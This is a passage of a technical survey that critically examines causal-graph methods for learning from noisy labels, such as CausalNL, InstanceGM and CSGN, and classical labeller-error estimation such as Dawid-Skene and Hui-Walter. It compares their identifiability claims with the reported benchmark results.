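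Clothing1M makes the inference even harder to defend. If Yao, Zhou and colleagues are right that this dataset is causal, CausalNL beat its competitors on a dataset where its central assumption is false. A better experiment would compare CausalNL with a model of the same size that assumes the reverse causal direction, on datasets whose direction is known from how they were made. It would test whether each model performs better on the datasets that match its assumption.

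## How have later models changed the causal graph?

In CausalNL's graph, the noisy label has two direct causes, the photograph and the true digit. Later researchers have redrawn this graph, mostly because they disagree about why annotators choose wrong labels. Each model also needs a way to tie its variable Y to the true label, and this has mostly come from outside the graph.

### The same graph with different training

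*Instance-Dependent Noisy Label Learning via Graphical Modelling* (Garg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) keeps CausalNL's graph and changes the training. Its method, InstanceGM, replaces co-teaching, which ignores examples with a high loss, with an existing method called DivideMix. DivideMix fits two normal distributions to the losses of all the examples, one for labels that are probably right and one for labels that are probably wrong. It keeps the labels of the first group and treats the second group as unlabelled inputs for semi-supervised learning.

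The other change is to the image decoder. CausalNL scores a reconstructed image by its pixel error, which leaves out constants that a real log-probability would contain. This puts the score out of proportion to the other terms of the objective, so Yao and colleagues had to balance them with weights. Garg and colleagues use the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which covers the same 0 to 1 range as the pixel values, and include its constants. They can then add the four terms without weights, which brings the sum closer to a true lower bound. They still add the DivideMix loss, which does not come from the causal model.

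Both changes raised accuracy in the reported experiments, but neither rules out any clean posterior that CausalNL allowed. In InstanceGM too, the examples with low losses determine what Y means.

### Correcting a classifier's predictions

*From Noisy Prediction to True Label* (Bae, Shin and colleagues, 2022) drops the step of generating the image. Bae, Shin and colleagues argue that redrawing a detailed photograph is hard and isn't the goal. Generating the image also requires a model to separate the effects of the true label, Y, from those of other causes, Z, which classification doesn't require. For example, if a digit's gaps look closed, it could be an 8 or a 5 filled in by a smear, so evidence of a smear counts against the 8.

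Their method, noisy prediction calibration, takes the photograph as given. Arrows run from X to Y, and from both X and Y to the noisy label. The method starts with a classifier that has already trained on noisy labels, and it corrects that classifier's prediction, Ŷ, without retraining it. The correction uses a matrix H(x), whose entry in row k and column j is the probability that the true label is j when the classifier predicts k:

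P(Y = j | x) = Σₖ Hₖⱼ(x) · P(Ŷ = k | x)

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing an 8 and a 30% probability of showing a 5. Suppose also that the true digit is an 8 in 60% of cases where the classifier predicts 8 and in 10% of cases where it predicts 5. The corrected probability of an 8 is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%.

Bae and colleagues prove that H follows from the transition matrix if the prediction is independent of the true label given the noisy one. In the notation used here, the formula is

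Hₖⱼ(x) = P(Y = j | x) / P(Ŷ = k | x) · Σᵢ P(Ŷ = k | Ỹ = i, x) · Tⱼᵢ(x)

The right-hand side contains both original unknowns, the transition matrix and the clean posterior. The formula relates the two kinds of correction but doesn't identify either matrix.

For each photograph, the method finds the nearest neighbours among the examples the classifier is confident about and takes their most common label. It then sets a prior over the true label that favours this class. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities, with a parameter of 1 + ρ for the favoured class and 1 for every other class. With ten digits and ρ = 10, the favoured digit has an expected prior probability of 55% and every other digit has 5%.

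This works if similar inputs share a class and confident predictions are usually right. If the classifier has learned to confidently classify smeared 5s as 8s, the neighbours of a smeared 5 will suggest the wrong label. The assumption that similar inputs share a class connects P(X) to the labels, as many semi-supervised methods do, but the graph doesn't justify this connection, because the input causes the label if we read its arrows causally.

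### Several labels per image

In *Correcting Noisy Multilabel Predictions*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to extend noisy prediction calibration to images that can have several labels at once, such as "person" and "bicycle", but found that it didn't work. The method relies on a penalty for corrected labels that stray from the prior. If only one to three of 20 possible labels apply to an image, almost any two sets of labels agree on most of the absent ones, so the penalty gives little guidance. In their test, the training loss fell steadily while the loss on images outside the training set fluctuated at random.

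In one later model, labeling mistakes come from a random shift in a latent variable z. The true labels are produced from z and the image. The shift turns z into a nearby ẑ, and the noisy labels are produced from ẑ and the image. The shift follows a Student distribution, which allows occasional large jumps. The same decoder produces both sets of labels, so the wrong labels should still form plausible combinations. For instance, a shift might turn "person and bicycle" into "person and motorbike".

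Huang and colleagues prove two theorems about this model. The first shows that training reduces an upper bound on the distance between the inferred distribution of z and the one the model implies. The second bounds how far wrong labels can move the inferred z. Neither theorem shows that z leads to the true labels. A decoder that ignored z could still match how often each noisy label occurs for a given image, while treating the noisy labels as correct.

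An optional set of clean labels can supply the missing information. For one dataset, they used 251 clean images alongside 4,509 noisy ones.

### Content and style

Deng, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning*, return to generating the image, but split the latent variables into content and style. When someone writes a digit, the choice of digit (Y) determines the content, meaning the characteristics that make a 5 a 5. Style covers everything else, such as the person's handwriting. The graph has these arrows:

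- from Y to content
- from Y, content and style to X
- from X, content and style to Ỹ

The arrows from content and style to the noisy label Ỹ reflect the view that people judge images by concepts rather than pixels. The model also has an arrow from X to Ỹ because annotators look at finer details when an image is difficult. It has no direct arrow from Y to Ỹ, which fits cases where annotators can't check the true digit.

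CausalNL gives its latent variables the same normal distribution for every class. Deng and colleagues point out that latent variables with such a prior are not identifiable. They instead let the distribution of the content depend on the class, which makes it a mixture of normal distributions overall, and they say this mixture guarantees identifiability.

Identification here requires an assumption about the shape of a distribution, as in Teicher's theorem on normal mixtures, and the causal arrows alone would not provide that assumption. Even if the mixture is uniquely determined, its components could correspond to fonts instead of digits. The method uses co-teaching to infer the components from the noisy labels, so whether they match the true classes again depends on which examples have low losses.

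The networks also depart from the graph. Style causes the image in the graph, but the image decoder receives only Y and the content. Only the label decoder uses the style variables, so they will tend to represent whatever helps predict the annotator's label, even if it isn't style in the ordinary sense.

### Features that cause both the image and the mistake

*Learning the Latent Causal Structure for Modeling Label Noise* (Lin, Yao and Liu, 2024) removes the arrow from the image to the noisy label. It shows two CIFAR-10 pictures of cats that annotators labelled as dogs. If an annotator is biased by the "presence of fur", then fur is a latent feature that affects both the picture and the mistake, and two furry cats should have similar transition matrices. Some earlier methods had to define in advance which inputs have similar matrices, but Lin and colleagues want the model to learn this from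 the features.

Their method is called CSGN, and its structural causal model has three kinds of equation:

- Zᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ(Y) · Zⱼ + Nᵢ
- X = f(M_X ⊙ Z, S) + noise
- Ỹ = g(M_Ỹ ⊙ Z) + noise

In the first equation, each feature in Z is a weighted sum of the features that cause it, plus its own normally distributed random term Nᵢ. This lets features cause one another, as when the sun makes a picture brighter. The weights and the distribution of each random term depend on the true label, so fur might matter a lot for mistaking a cat for a dog, while shape might matter more for mistaking a house for a car.

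In the second equation, S stands for influences on the image that are unrelated to the class, such as rotation. The third equation contains neither X nor Y, so the true label affects the noisy label only through the features.

M_X and M_Ỹ are masks, lists with one number for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its number in the mask. A zero removes the feature from that output, so fur could affect both the picture and the label while another feature affects only the picture. The masks are learned during training, and a penalty on the sum of their absolute values pushes unhelpful entries towards zero.

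In each training step, a classifier first predicts the true label from the picture. An encoder infers Z and S from the picture and the predicted label. One decoder reconstructs the picture from S and the masked features, and another predicts the annotator's label from the masked features alone. The objective combines a lower bound like CausalNL's with the mask penalty and a semi-supervised classification loss.

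Removing the arrow from X to Ỹ conflicts with Castro and colleagues' editing test. If someone retouched a picture to hide a cat's fur, an annotator who would have called the cat a dog might no longer do so. In CSGN's graph, the retouching wouldn't change the label, because the label depends on the cat's real fur. This matters little for clear pictures, since they reveal the features and the data would look the same with or without the arrow. But if a picture is blurred, the graph allows the noisy label to carry information about fur that the annotator couldn't see.

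### Fifteen classes for four features

Lin and colleagues support CSGN with an identifiability theorem from earlier work on latent causal models. Under its conditions, the learned features match the true ones except for their order, scale and a constant shift. For example, fur might be learned as the third feature and on a different scale, but not as a blend of fur and shape. However, data can narrow down the arrows between features only to a group of graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

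The theorem requires that, for a fixed style, different feature values always lead to different outputs. The weights between features must also be zero when the label variable is zero. The classes must differ from one another in enough ways, which sets a minimum number of classes.

Within one class, the four features follow a joint normal distribution with 14 parameters: four means, four variances and six covariances. The theorem requires 14 linearly independent differences between a reference class and the other classes, so there must be at least 15 classes. For m features, the minimum number of classes is m + m(m + 1)/2 + 1.

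| Latent features | Parameters per class | Classes required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 |
| 12 | 90 | 91 |

Lin and colleagues use four features in their main experiments. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST each have ten classes, which allow only nine differences, so the condition cannot hold on either dataset. CIFAR-100 has enough classes, but they may not differ in the required ways. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, CSGN might still find the right features with ten classes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

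Three features would have met the minimum for ten classes, probably with little loss of accuracy, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed when the number of features varied from 1 to 12. Good accuracy therefore does not show that the features are identified.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the whole distribution of the data within each class, which a single example isn't enough to determine. The paper therefore understates the requirement when it describes it as 15 clean examples from distinct classes, or 15 for each combination of styles if style changes the model's parameters.

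Another experiment tested whether CSGN recovers a known graph, using the two-moons dataset with a label error rate that depended only on a point's second coordinate. The model learned a weight of −0.0008 between the two features, practically no link. Its mask for the noisy label had the values 0.0000 and 0.0232, so the label depended on just one feature. Both results match the paper's description of the data. But the theorem requires six classes for two features, and this dataset had only two classes, so the theorem doesn't explain the success. The test also doesn't show that CSGN can find a causal link between features, because neither feature caused the other in this data.

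### Where CSGN gets its clean labels

The theorem treats the true label as observed. What it identifies is the features, given the true labels, and not the labels themselves.

CSGN selects examples with low losses and treats their recorded labels as true. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, it selected about 25,000 of the 50,000 training images, and 97.9% of their labels were correct. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise rate, it selected about 27,000 images, and 85.6% of their labels were correct.

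The model could not learn how labelling mistakes happen from the selected examples alone, even if the selection were perfect. Examples are selected because their noisy labels seem right, so a perfect selection would contain only examples whose noisy and true labels match, and no furry cats labelled as dogs. The model has to learn about mistakes from the remaining examples, for which it uses the classifier's prediction as the true label. If the classifier has learned to call furry cats dogs, its prediction matches the wrong label, and the model treats that label as correct.

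CSGN's identifiability result depends on clean labels and on the assumption that the features have linear links and normal distributions that vary by class. The graph shows which variables are connected, but that alone would not identify the features.

### An input that causes its true label

*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reverses the arrow between the input and the true label. It divides the input into a noise-resistant part, X₁, which causes the true label, and a noise-sensitive part, X₂, which contributes to the noisy label. A latent variable Z, such as bad lighting or a careless annotator, can affect X₂, the noisy label or both. The true label also affects the noisy label directly. Because the input is now a cause of the true label, the independent mechanisms principle no longer suggests that unlabelled inputs will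 help. The method also does not model how inputs arise.

They define a "causal transition matrix", P(Ỹ | do(Y), X). The expression do(Y) means that someone sets the true label from outside instead of letting X₁ determine it. The abstract promises that this matrix approximates the ordinary transition matrix "with theoretical guarantee". The guarantee consists of two theorems:

P(Ỹ | do(Y), X) = P(Ỹ | Y, X₂)

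P(Y | do(X₁)) = P(Y | X₁)

The first holds "if we recover" X₂, and the second if we recover X₁. Both replace a causal quantity with an ordinary conditional probability, but these probabilities still involve Y, which the learner doesn't observe. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and use co-teaching to make Y partly observed. Their two assumptions are that Y is partly observed and that X₁ and X₂ are separable. They call these relatively mild, but meeting them is most of the difficulty in recovering true labels.

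The graph does help by reducing the number of unknowns. All inputs with the same X₂ share a transition matrix, so the noise within each such group is class-conditional. However, class-conditional flip rates are still not identifiable without additional information, such as anchor points.

It is also unclear whether the method finds the right X₁ and X₂. It is designed to extract an X₁ that predicts every noisy label with equal probability. This conflicts with the graph, in which X₁ causes the true label and the true label causes the noisy one. If annotators are right more often than not, X₁ has to help predict their labels. The penalty printed in the paper wouldn't make the probabilities equal anyway, because it depends only on the sum of the network's outputs and not on how evenly they are spread. For X₂, a second network is rewarded when its output makes the noisy label easier to predict,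 but this doesn't ensure that it finds the part of the input the theorem refers to.

### Errors that come in a few kinds

Many noisy labels now come from other models, whose mistakes tend to follow patterns. Ren (2026), in *MIND*, studies such mistakes mainly in 3D scans of rooms, where every point needs a label such as "wall" or "chair". In the graph, the input selects a latent error mode, and the mode and the true label together produce the noisy label. Once the mode and the true label are known, the input has no further effect. The transition matrix for an input is then a weighted average of K basis matrices, one per mode:

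T(x) = Σₖ ωₖ(x) · T⁽ᵏ⁾

The weight ωₖ(x) is the probability that input x is in mode k. For one dataset with 16 modes and 13 classes, the learner has to estimate the weights and sixteen 13-by-13 tables, instead of a separate table for every input.

To find the modes, Ren divides the network's internal features into 16 equal blocks and trains each block to represent something different. A point's weights depend on how active each block is. Walls, boards and doors mostly activated the same block, which fits their shared flat, vertical shape. Beams and columns shared another. Tables and chairs, which have both flat surfaces and thin legs, activated both blocks.

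The identifiability theorem assumes that each mode has a region of the network's feature space where inputs are certain to be in that mode (the anchor-subspace assumption). It also requires each mode's matrix to be diagonally dominant, which roughly means that correct labels outweigh errors, and the matrices to have full rank. Under these conditions, the basis matrices and the weights are unique up to renumbering the modes.

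These conditions are too weak to identify the matrix. According to the proof sketch, the noisy labels in an anchor region reveal its matrix because only one matrix applies there. But a region with a single matrix is a case of class-conditional noise. In the earlier example with noisy posteriors between 0.2 and 0.9, two different matrices fitted the same data, and both meet the theorem's conditions because they are diagonally dominant and have full rank. An anchor region determines an input's error mode but not its class. To identify the matrix, each region would also need ordinary anchor points or some other information about the classes.

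Ren also considers regions where inputs are in a given mode with probability only 1 − ε, and shows that the error in the basis matrix grows at most in proportion to ε. This calculation assumes that the learner can observe how often each true class receives each label.

In practice, MIND uses the predictions of the network it is training to count how often each *predicted* class receives each label. If an annotator model labels boards as walls and the network learns to do the same, the network's predictions match the wrong labels, and the estimated matrix shows no error. Ren concedes that the anchor assumption may fail when error patterns can't be distinguished from the features of real classes.

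## Do the accuracy gains come from the causal structure?

CausalNL and its successors often classify more accurately than other methods, but each combines a causal graph with techniques that raise accuracy by themselves. A fair test would change only the graph. Lin and colleagues came close to this when they replaced the generative models in two older methods with their own.

### Swapping the generative model

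The two older methods, CausalNL and InstanceGM, use the same causal graph but handle suspicious examples differently. CausalNL uses co-teaching, which skips them, while InstanceGM uses DivideMix, which keeps them as unlabelled inputs. Lin and colleagues put CSGN's generative model into each method, left the other settings unchanged, and trained on data with artificial instance-dependent label noise. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly, and includes DivideMix alone, which has no causal graph, for comparison.

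| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalNL | 89.76 | 80.97 | 57.93 |
| CausalNL with CSGN's model | 91.29 | 89.49 | 88.83 |
| InstanceGM | 96.00 | 95.99 | 95.81 |
| InstanceGM with CSGN's model | 96.59 | 96.52 | 96.32 |
| DivideMix alone | 95.75 | 95.30 | 86.30 |

With half the labels wrong, the swap raised CausalNL's accuracy by 31 points and InstanceGM's by half a point. Lin and colleagues conclude that their account of how the data arose is more effective than the older one. But the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the method. InstanceGM beat CausalNL by 38 points when both used the same graph, because InstanceGM also used DivideMix and a better image loss.

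InstanceGM had little room to improve on CIFAR-10. It had more on CIFAR-100, where swapping in CSGN's generative model raised its accuracy at 50% noise from 76.64% to 79.23%. The new model seems to help, but perhaps not because its causal graph is correct. The program that made the artificial noise used both the image and its reference label to choose the wrong label. CausalNL's graph correctly includes arrows from both to the noisy label, yet it did worse than CSGN's graph, which has neither arrow.

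The swap also changed parts of the model other than the causal arrows. In CSGN's model, the distribution of the latent features depends on the class, and the label decoder takes a few features as input instead of a reconstructed image. Its image encoder and decoder have six hidden layers each, compared with four in the original CausalNL. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain.

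The label errors in Lin and colleagues' two-moons data suited CSGN's graph. CSGN classified 98.07% of points correctly and CausalNL 97.88%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Their errors in estimating the transition matrix were also close, at 0.10 for CSGN and 0.12 for CausalNL.

### Networks and training settings

CausalNL scored 57.93% in this experiment, far below the 77.39% that Yao and colleagues published for the same dataset and noise rate. Lin and colleagues describe a different set-up, which they presumably used for the older methods too.

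| | Yao and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-34 | PreAct ResNet-18 |
| Optimizer | Adam | Stochastic gradient descent |
| Passes through the data | 150 | 200 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Plain training, 20% noise | 75.81% | 86.04% |
| CausalNL, 20% noise | 81.47% | 89.76% |
| Plain training, 50% noise | 39.42% | 53.97% |
| CausalNL, 50% noise | 77.39% | 57.93% |

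At 20% noise, plain training was 10 points more accurate in the newer set-up than in the older one, even though the newer set-up's network has fewer layers. Plain training in the newer set-up was also more accurate than the published CausalNL at 20%, 30% and 40% noise. Training settings can therefore change accuracy by more than the gains that papers attribute to a causal model.

The drop at 50% noise is harder to explain. Longer training gives a network more time to memorise wrong labels, but plain training improved under the same change. Chance probably contributed, since the re-run's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. If the 67.39% in the conference version of the CausalNL paper is the correct figure, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 9, which is not much more than one standard deviation. Nobody seems to have changed the settings one at a time to find the cause.

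In the re-run, CausalNL's lead over plain training at 50% noise fell from 38 points to 4. It did better on Fashion-MNIST, where it reached 90.13% accuracy at the same noise rate, compared with 83.99% for co-teaching and 83.35% for DivideMix.

### Selecting clean examples

CausalNL contains co-teaching, so comparing it with co-teaching alone shows roughly what its generative model adds. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were within one point of each other at noise rates from 10% to 40%. At 50%, CausalNL led by 6 points, but its results varied by more than that between runs. On CIFAR-100, co-teaching alone was slightly more accurate at every noise rate except 50%.

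Lin and colleagues tested CSGN's parts more directly. At 50% noise on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 95.88% to 88.10% when they removed the generative loss and the mask penalty. At lower noise rates, the same change lowered accuracy by less than one point. They also replaced CSGN's selection and semi-supervised learning with PES, a simpler method based on stopping training early. PES alone reached 82.70% at 50% noise, and adding the generative loss raised this to 85.45%. So the generative loss helps in both settings, and it helps most when many labels are wrong.

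Selection seems to matter more. Plain training on all 50,000 images gave 53.97% accuracy, but plain training on only the roughly 25,000 images CSGN had selected gave 91.46%. This is most of the full method's gain, and it is better than DivideMix. However, the generative loss had already influenced the classifier that selected those images, so modelling the images may help mainly by improving the selection.

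Even this wouldn't show that the causal direction matters. Redrawing images gives a network an extra task, which can prevent it from memorising labels whether or not classes cause images. The ablation removed the whole generative loss, so it can't separate the effect of the extra task from the benefit of a correct graph.

Li and colleagues also depend on selecting clean examples, although in their graph the input causes the true label. They built the semi-supervised version of their method on ProMix, an existing selection method, and warn that heavy noise could make clean labels hard to obtain.

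### Results on human labels

Artificial noise may favour some models, so labels from people are a better test. CIFAR-10N contains labels for CIFAR-10 images that Wei and colleagues collected from crowd workers. Its "Worst" version uses a wrong label if any of an image's three workers made a mistake, so about 40% of its labels are wrong. "Random 1" uses one worker's label per image, and 17% of them are wrong. The table gives Lin and colleagues' accuracy figures.

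| Method | Models how images arise? | "Worst" | "Random 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 77.17 | 85.79 |
| Co-teaching | No | 79.51 | 88.77 |
| CausalNL | Yes | 78.48 | 88.08 |
| DivideMix | No | 93.41 | 95.32 |
| CSGN | Yes | 94.01 | 95.47 |

DivideMix gained 16 points over plain training on "Worst", and CSGN added another 0.6. CausalNL did worse than co-teaching alone on all five sets of CIFAR-10N labels and on CIFAR-100N, the equivalent dataset with 100 classes. CSGN beat DivideMix by more on CIFAR-100N, 71.99% to 69.45%.

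The "Worst" labels are chosen by comparing the workers' answers with the reference label to pick out a wrong one, so they aren't a pure sample of human judgement. This selection adds a direct arrow from the reference label to the recorded one. "Random 1" avoids this, and CSGN leads by only 0.15 points there. Lin and colleagues also gave the generative loss a weight of 0.1 on human labels and 0.5 on artificial noise.

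### Using unlabelled inputs without a graph

DivideMix's success is consistent with the idea that labels cause inputs. It learns from unlabelled inputs, which should work in an anticausal task under the independent mechanisms principle. A method can therefore benefit from the causal direction without containing a causal graph.

Yao, Gong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Which is Better for Learning with Noisy Labels* that semi-supervised methods depend heavily on how the data arose. They predict that these methods should not help if the features cause the label, and that methods that model the label noise should be unaffected by the causal direction. They also propose a way to discover the causal direction from the noisy data when it is unknown.

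The prediction is hard to test on Clothing1M, a collection of shopping pictures. Feng and colleagues list accuracies of 69.03% for plain training, 74.76% for DivideMix, which is semi-supervised, and at most 72.24% for methods that use a transition matrix. Yao, Zhou and colleagues believe that the pictures cause the labels, in which case DivideMix should not have gained 5.7 points over plain training. But their own statistical test indicated that the labels cause the pictures, in which case the theory predicts the gain. DivideMix also trains two networks and blends pairs of examples, as mixup does, and either could improve accuracy whichever way the causation runs.

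Feng and colleagues' own method, which combines a transition matrix with pretraining and mixup, reaches 72.24% accuracy. The method does not model how images are generated, yet it equals CausalNL's published accuracy on this dataset.

### Does a better transition matrix raise accuracy?

Causal models might still estimate the transition matrix more accurately. CSGN estimated it better than two non-causal methods on four datasets with artificial noise. But Lin and colleagues took the true-label probabilities for this measurement from a classifier trained on clean data, so the result is better evidence about the noise model than about recovering labels from noisy data alone.

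Accurate matrices do not guarantee accurate classifiers. Feng and colleagues show why memorisation eventually cancels the benefit of correction even with the exact matrix. If a network can fit each recorded label ỹ separately, the corrected loss for an input x is lowest when the network puts all its confidence in the class

k* = the class k with the largest Tₖỹ(x)

A network that memorises the training data predicts the class that most often produces each recorded label. If 30% of 5s are labelled 8 and 30% of 8s are labelled 5, the class most likely to produce the label 8 is 8, so the network returns the recorded label, as it would without correction.

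Other training techniques can prevent much of this. Feng and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 with half the labels replaced at random. Plain training reached 79.4% accuracy and standard correction reached 79.8%. Mixup alone, which doesn't use a transition matrix, reached 87.1%, which is most of the way to the 88.8% reached by correction with mixup and pretraining.

They also compared correction using the exact matrix with perfect selection of the correctly labelled examples. Selection was more accurate with one label per image, but the gap narrowed as the number of labels per image rose to ten. Correction also gave more reliable probabilities. A causal model that recovered the noise process perfectly could therefore be less accurate than a good selection method, yet come closer to the clean posterior.

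### When wrong labels look right

The selection methods also have a weakness, which Islam and colleagues exposed with a benchmark of 90 settings. They degraded inputs in controlled ways, such as blurring an image or adding speckles, and had four or five models label the results. They then picked one model's label at random for each example. A heavily speckled bird might look like a frog, so the wrong label fits the degraded image.

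They compared these labels with labels that unreliable models had given to undegraded CIFAR-10 images. The two sets of labels have similar noise rates in the table, and the classifiers trained on the original images in both cases.

| Source of the errors | Labels wrong | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable models | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Speckled images (Gaussian noise) | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
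| Images with very low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |

Co-teaching helped slightly with the first kind of error but lost about 16 points with the others. Speckles raised the share of "frog" labels by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images labelled "frog" were frogs. When so many images are mislabelled as the same class, a network can learn the errors easily, so a low loss no longer indicates a correct label.

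The DivideMix results need more caution. DivideMix was 13 to 15 points behind plain training even when only about a tenth of the labels were wrong, whereas Lin and colleagues found it 8 points ahead at that noise rate. The implementation or the smaller training set of 22,500 images may have put it at a disadvantage.

Islam and colleagues did not test CausalNL or CSGN. Their benchmark would suit such a test because the labelling models received only the degraded image. If the learner also trains on the degraded images, there is no direct arrow from the true class to the labels, as with a human annotator who sees only a photograph. The causal methods would also have to handle a selection step that picks many wrong labels.

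### An experiment that would isolate the causal part

The missing comparison is between two models that differ only in the direction of the arrow between X and Y. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide much of what this comparison needs in *Bridging Generative and Discriminative Noisy-Label Learning via Direction-Agnostic EM Formulation*. Their method alternates between estimating the true labels and updating the model, and it can assume either direction with almost the same networks. It doesn't redraw images, because they say redrawing lowers accuracy by directing training towards reconstruction. They report better accuracy than CausalNL and InstanceGM with less computation.

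To avoid generating images, they estimate P(X|Y) from a classifier's output, normalized over the training set. For example, suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing an 8, and its probabilities for 8 add up to 9,000 over all training photographs. The photograph's probability given the label 8 is then 0.9/9,000, or 0.0001. This is Bayes' rule with every training photograph treated as equally likely. It adds no knowledge of what 8s look like beyond what the classifier already has, so reversing the causal arrow in this method would be a weak test of whether such knowledge helps.

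A stronger test would compare two generative models of equal size, one for each causal direction, with the same image augmentation and the same fixed list of selected examples. It would need two datasets built so that the causal direction is known. In one, a program would pick a class at random and then generate an image from it. In the other, the images would come first, and a rule chosen independently of their distribution would assign the true labels. Labellers who see only the images would supply the noisy labels in both.

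If the causal assumption matters, the model in which labels cause inputs should do better on the first dataset but not on the second. If it does better on both, its advantage must come from something else, such as easier training. A control version could give the image decoder a random class instead of the inferred one. Any remaining gain could not come from a link between class and image. Researchers could also compute the clean posterior from the program and compare the models' probabilities with it, instead of relying on accuracy.

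## When do independent labellers or views reveal the true label?

Most of the models so far have only one recorded label per input. Several labels for the same input can reveal more about the true label if the labellers make their mistakes independently. This independence is easy to justify in an anticausal graph.

Suppose three people walk down a street on different days and write down the digit on every plate, with occasional mistakes. Each person's label is an effect of the true digit Y and of that person's own slips:

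- L₁ = g₁(Y, U₁)
- L₂ = g₂(Y, U₂)
- L₃ = g₃(Y, U₃)

The random terms U₁ to U₃ are independent of one another and of Y. Across the whole street, the labels are strongly related, because a plate that one person recorded as an 8 probably is an 8. But they are conditionally independent given the true label. Among plates that really carry an 8, L₁ varies only with U₁ and L₂ only with U₂, so knowing one person's label doesn't help us predict another's.

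The argument fails if the arrows point the other way. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever at least one of two sensors trips. If the alarm sounded and the left sensor didn't trip, the right one must have, so the sensors are dependent given their common effect. The argument can also fail if the graph leaves out an arrow or a common cause. If one person copied from another, or fog misled two people on the same day, their labels would be related even among the true 8s.

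### Three labellers and no answer key

Let the plates carry only 8s, coded as 1, and 5s, coded as −1, in equal numbers. Each labeller i is right with the same probability for both digits. Define

aᵢ = E[Lᵢ · Y] = 2 × accuracy − 1

This is 1 for a perfect labeller, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. Nobody can compute it directly, because Y is hidden. But anyone can multiply two labellers' labels, which gives 1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Since Y² is always 1, the average of this product is

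E[Lᵢ · Lⱼ] = E[(Lᵢ · Y)(Lⱼ · Y)] = aᵢ · aⱼ

The last step uses the conditional independence and the equal error rates for the two digits. Suppose the averages are 0.48 for labellers 1 and 2, 0.32 for labellers 1 and 3, and 0.24 for labellers 2 and 3, which means that the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the plates. Multiplying two of the averages and dividing by the other leaves the square of a single unknown:

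a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

a₂ = √(0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32) = 0.6

a₃ = √(0.32 × 0.24 / 0.48) = 0.4

The labellers are therefore right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) uses this reasoning to estimate the accuracy of simple labelling programs, and *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) builds a family of "triplet methods" on it.

Two labellers would not be enough. An average of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%. Knowing how often each labeller records an 8 doesn't help, because with balanced classes every labeller does so half the time.

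The square roots can also be negative. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ all change sign, the three products stay the same, so the data fit equally well if the true labels 5 and 8 are swapped and the labellers are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To rule this out, we have to assume that one particular labeller does better than chance. The signs of the products then determine whether the others do too. With more classes, a common assumption is that each label is more frequent for its own class than for any other, as in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*.

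A labeller who guesses at random doesn't help. If a₃ is 0, two of the averages are zero and the formula for a₁ divides zero by zero. A labeller barely better than chance helps little more, because the formula then divides by a small number that sampling error can easily double or halve.

Knowing the labellers' accuracies doesn't always determine a plate's true label either. If all three labellers record an 8, Bayes' rule gives an 8 a probability of 98.8%. If the best labeller records an 8 and the other two record a 5, the odds are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, so the probability of an 8 is 49%. The labels identify the error rates and the probability of each digit for a given plate.

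Real labellers often find one class harder than the other. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) extends the triplet method to this case if the learner already knows how common each class is. Its guarantee is weak. The error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

### Patient records and diagnostic tests

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes when compiling patient records, even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. The model allows any number of possible answers and gives each observer a separate table of error rates, in effect a personal transition matrix that is the same for every patient.

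Their method starts from a rough guess at the true answers and alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a current software version, describes as follows:

1. Use the current error tables and class frequencies to compute the probability of each true answer for each item.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each observer's error table.

Observers who often agree with the likely answers gain influence in the next round. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It finds error rates that fit the data well but doesn't show whether other error rates would fit equally well.

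*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how two labellers can be enough. Two tests with positive or negative results produce four combinations, whose frequencies sum to one, so only three are free. The five unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and the share of people who have the disease. A second population with a different share of sick people adds three more free frequencies but only one more unknown, provided that the tests' error rates are the same in both populations. This gives six equations for six unknowns. They have two mirror-image solutions, and the assumption that the standard test is better than chance picks one of them.

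Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the Mantoux test misses 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates.

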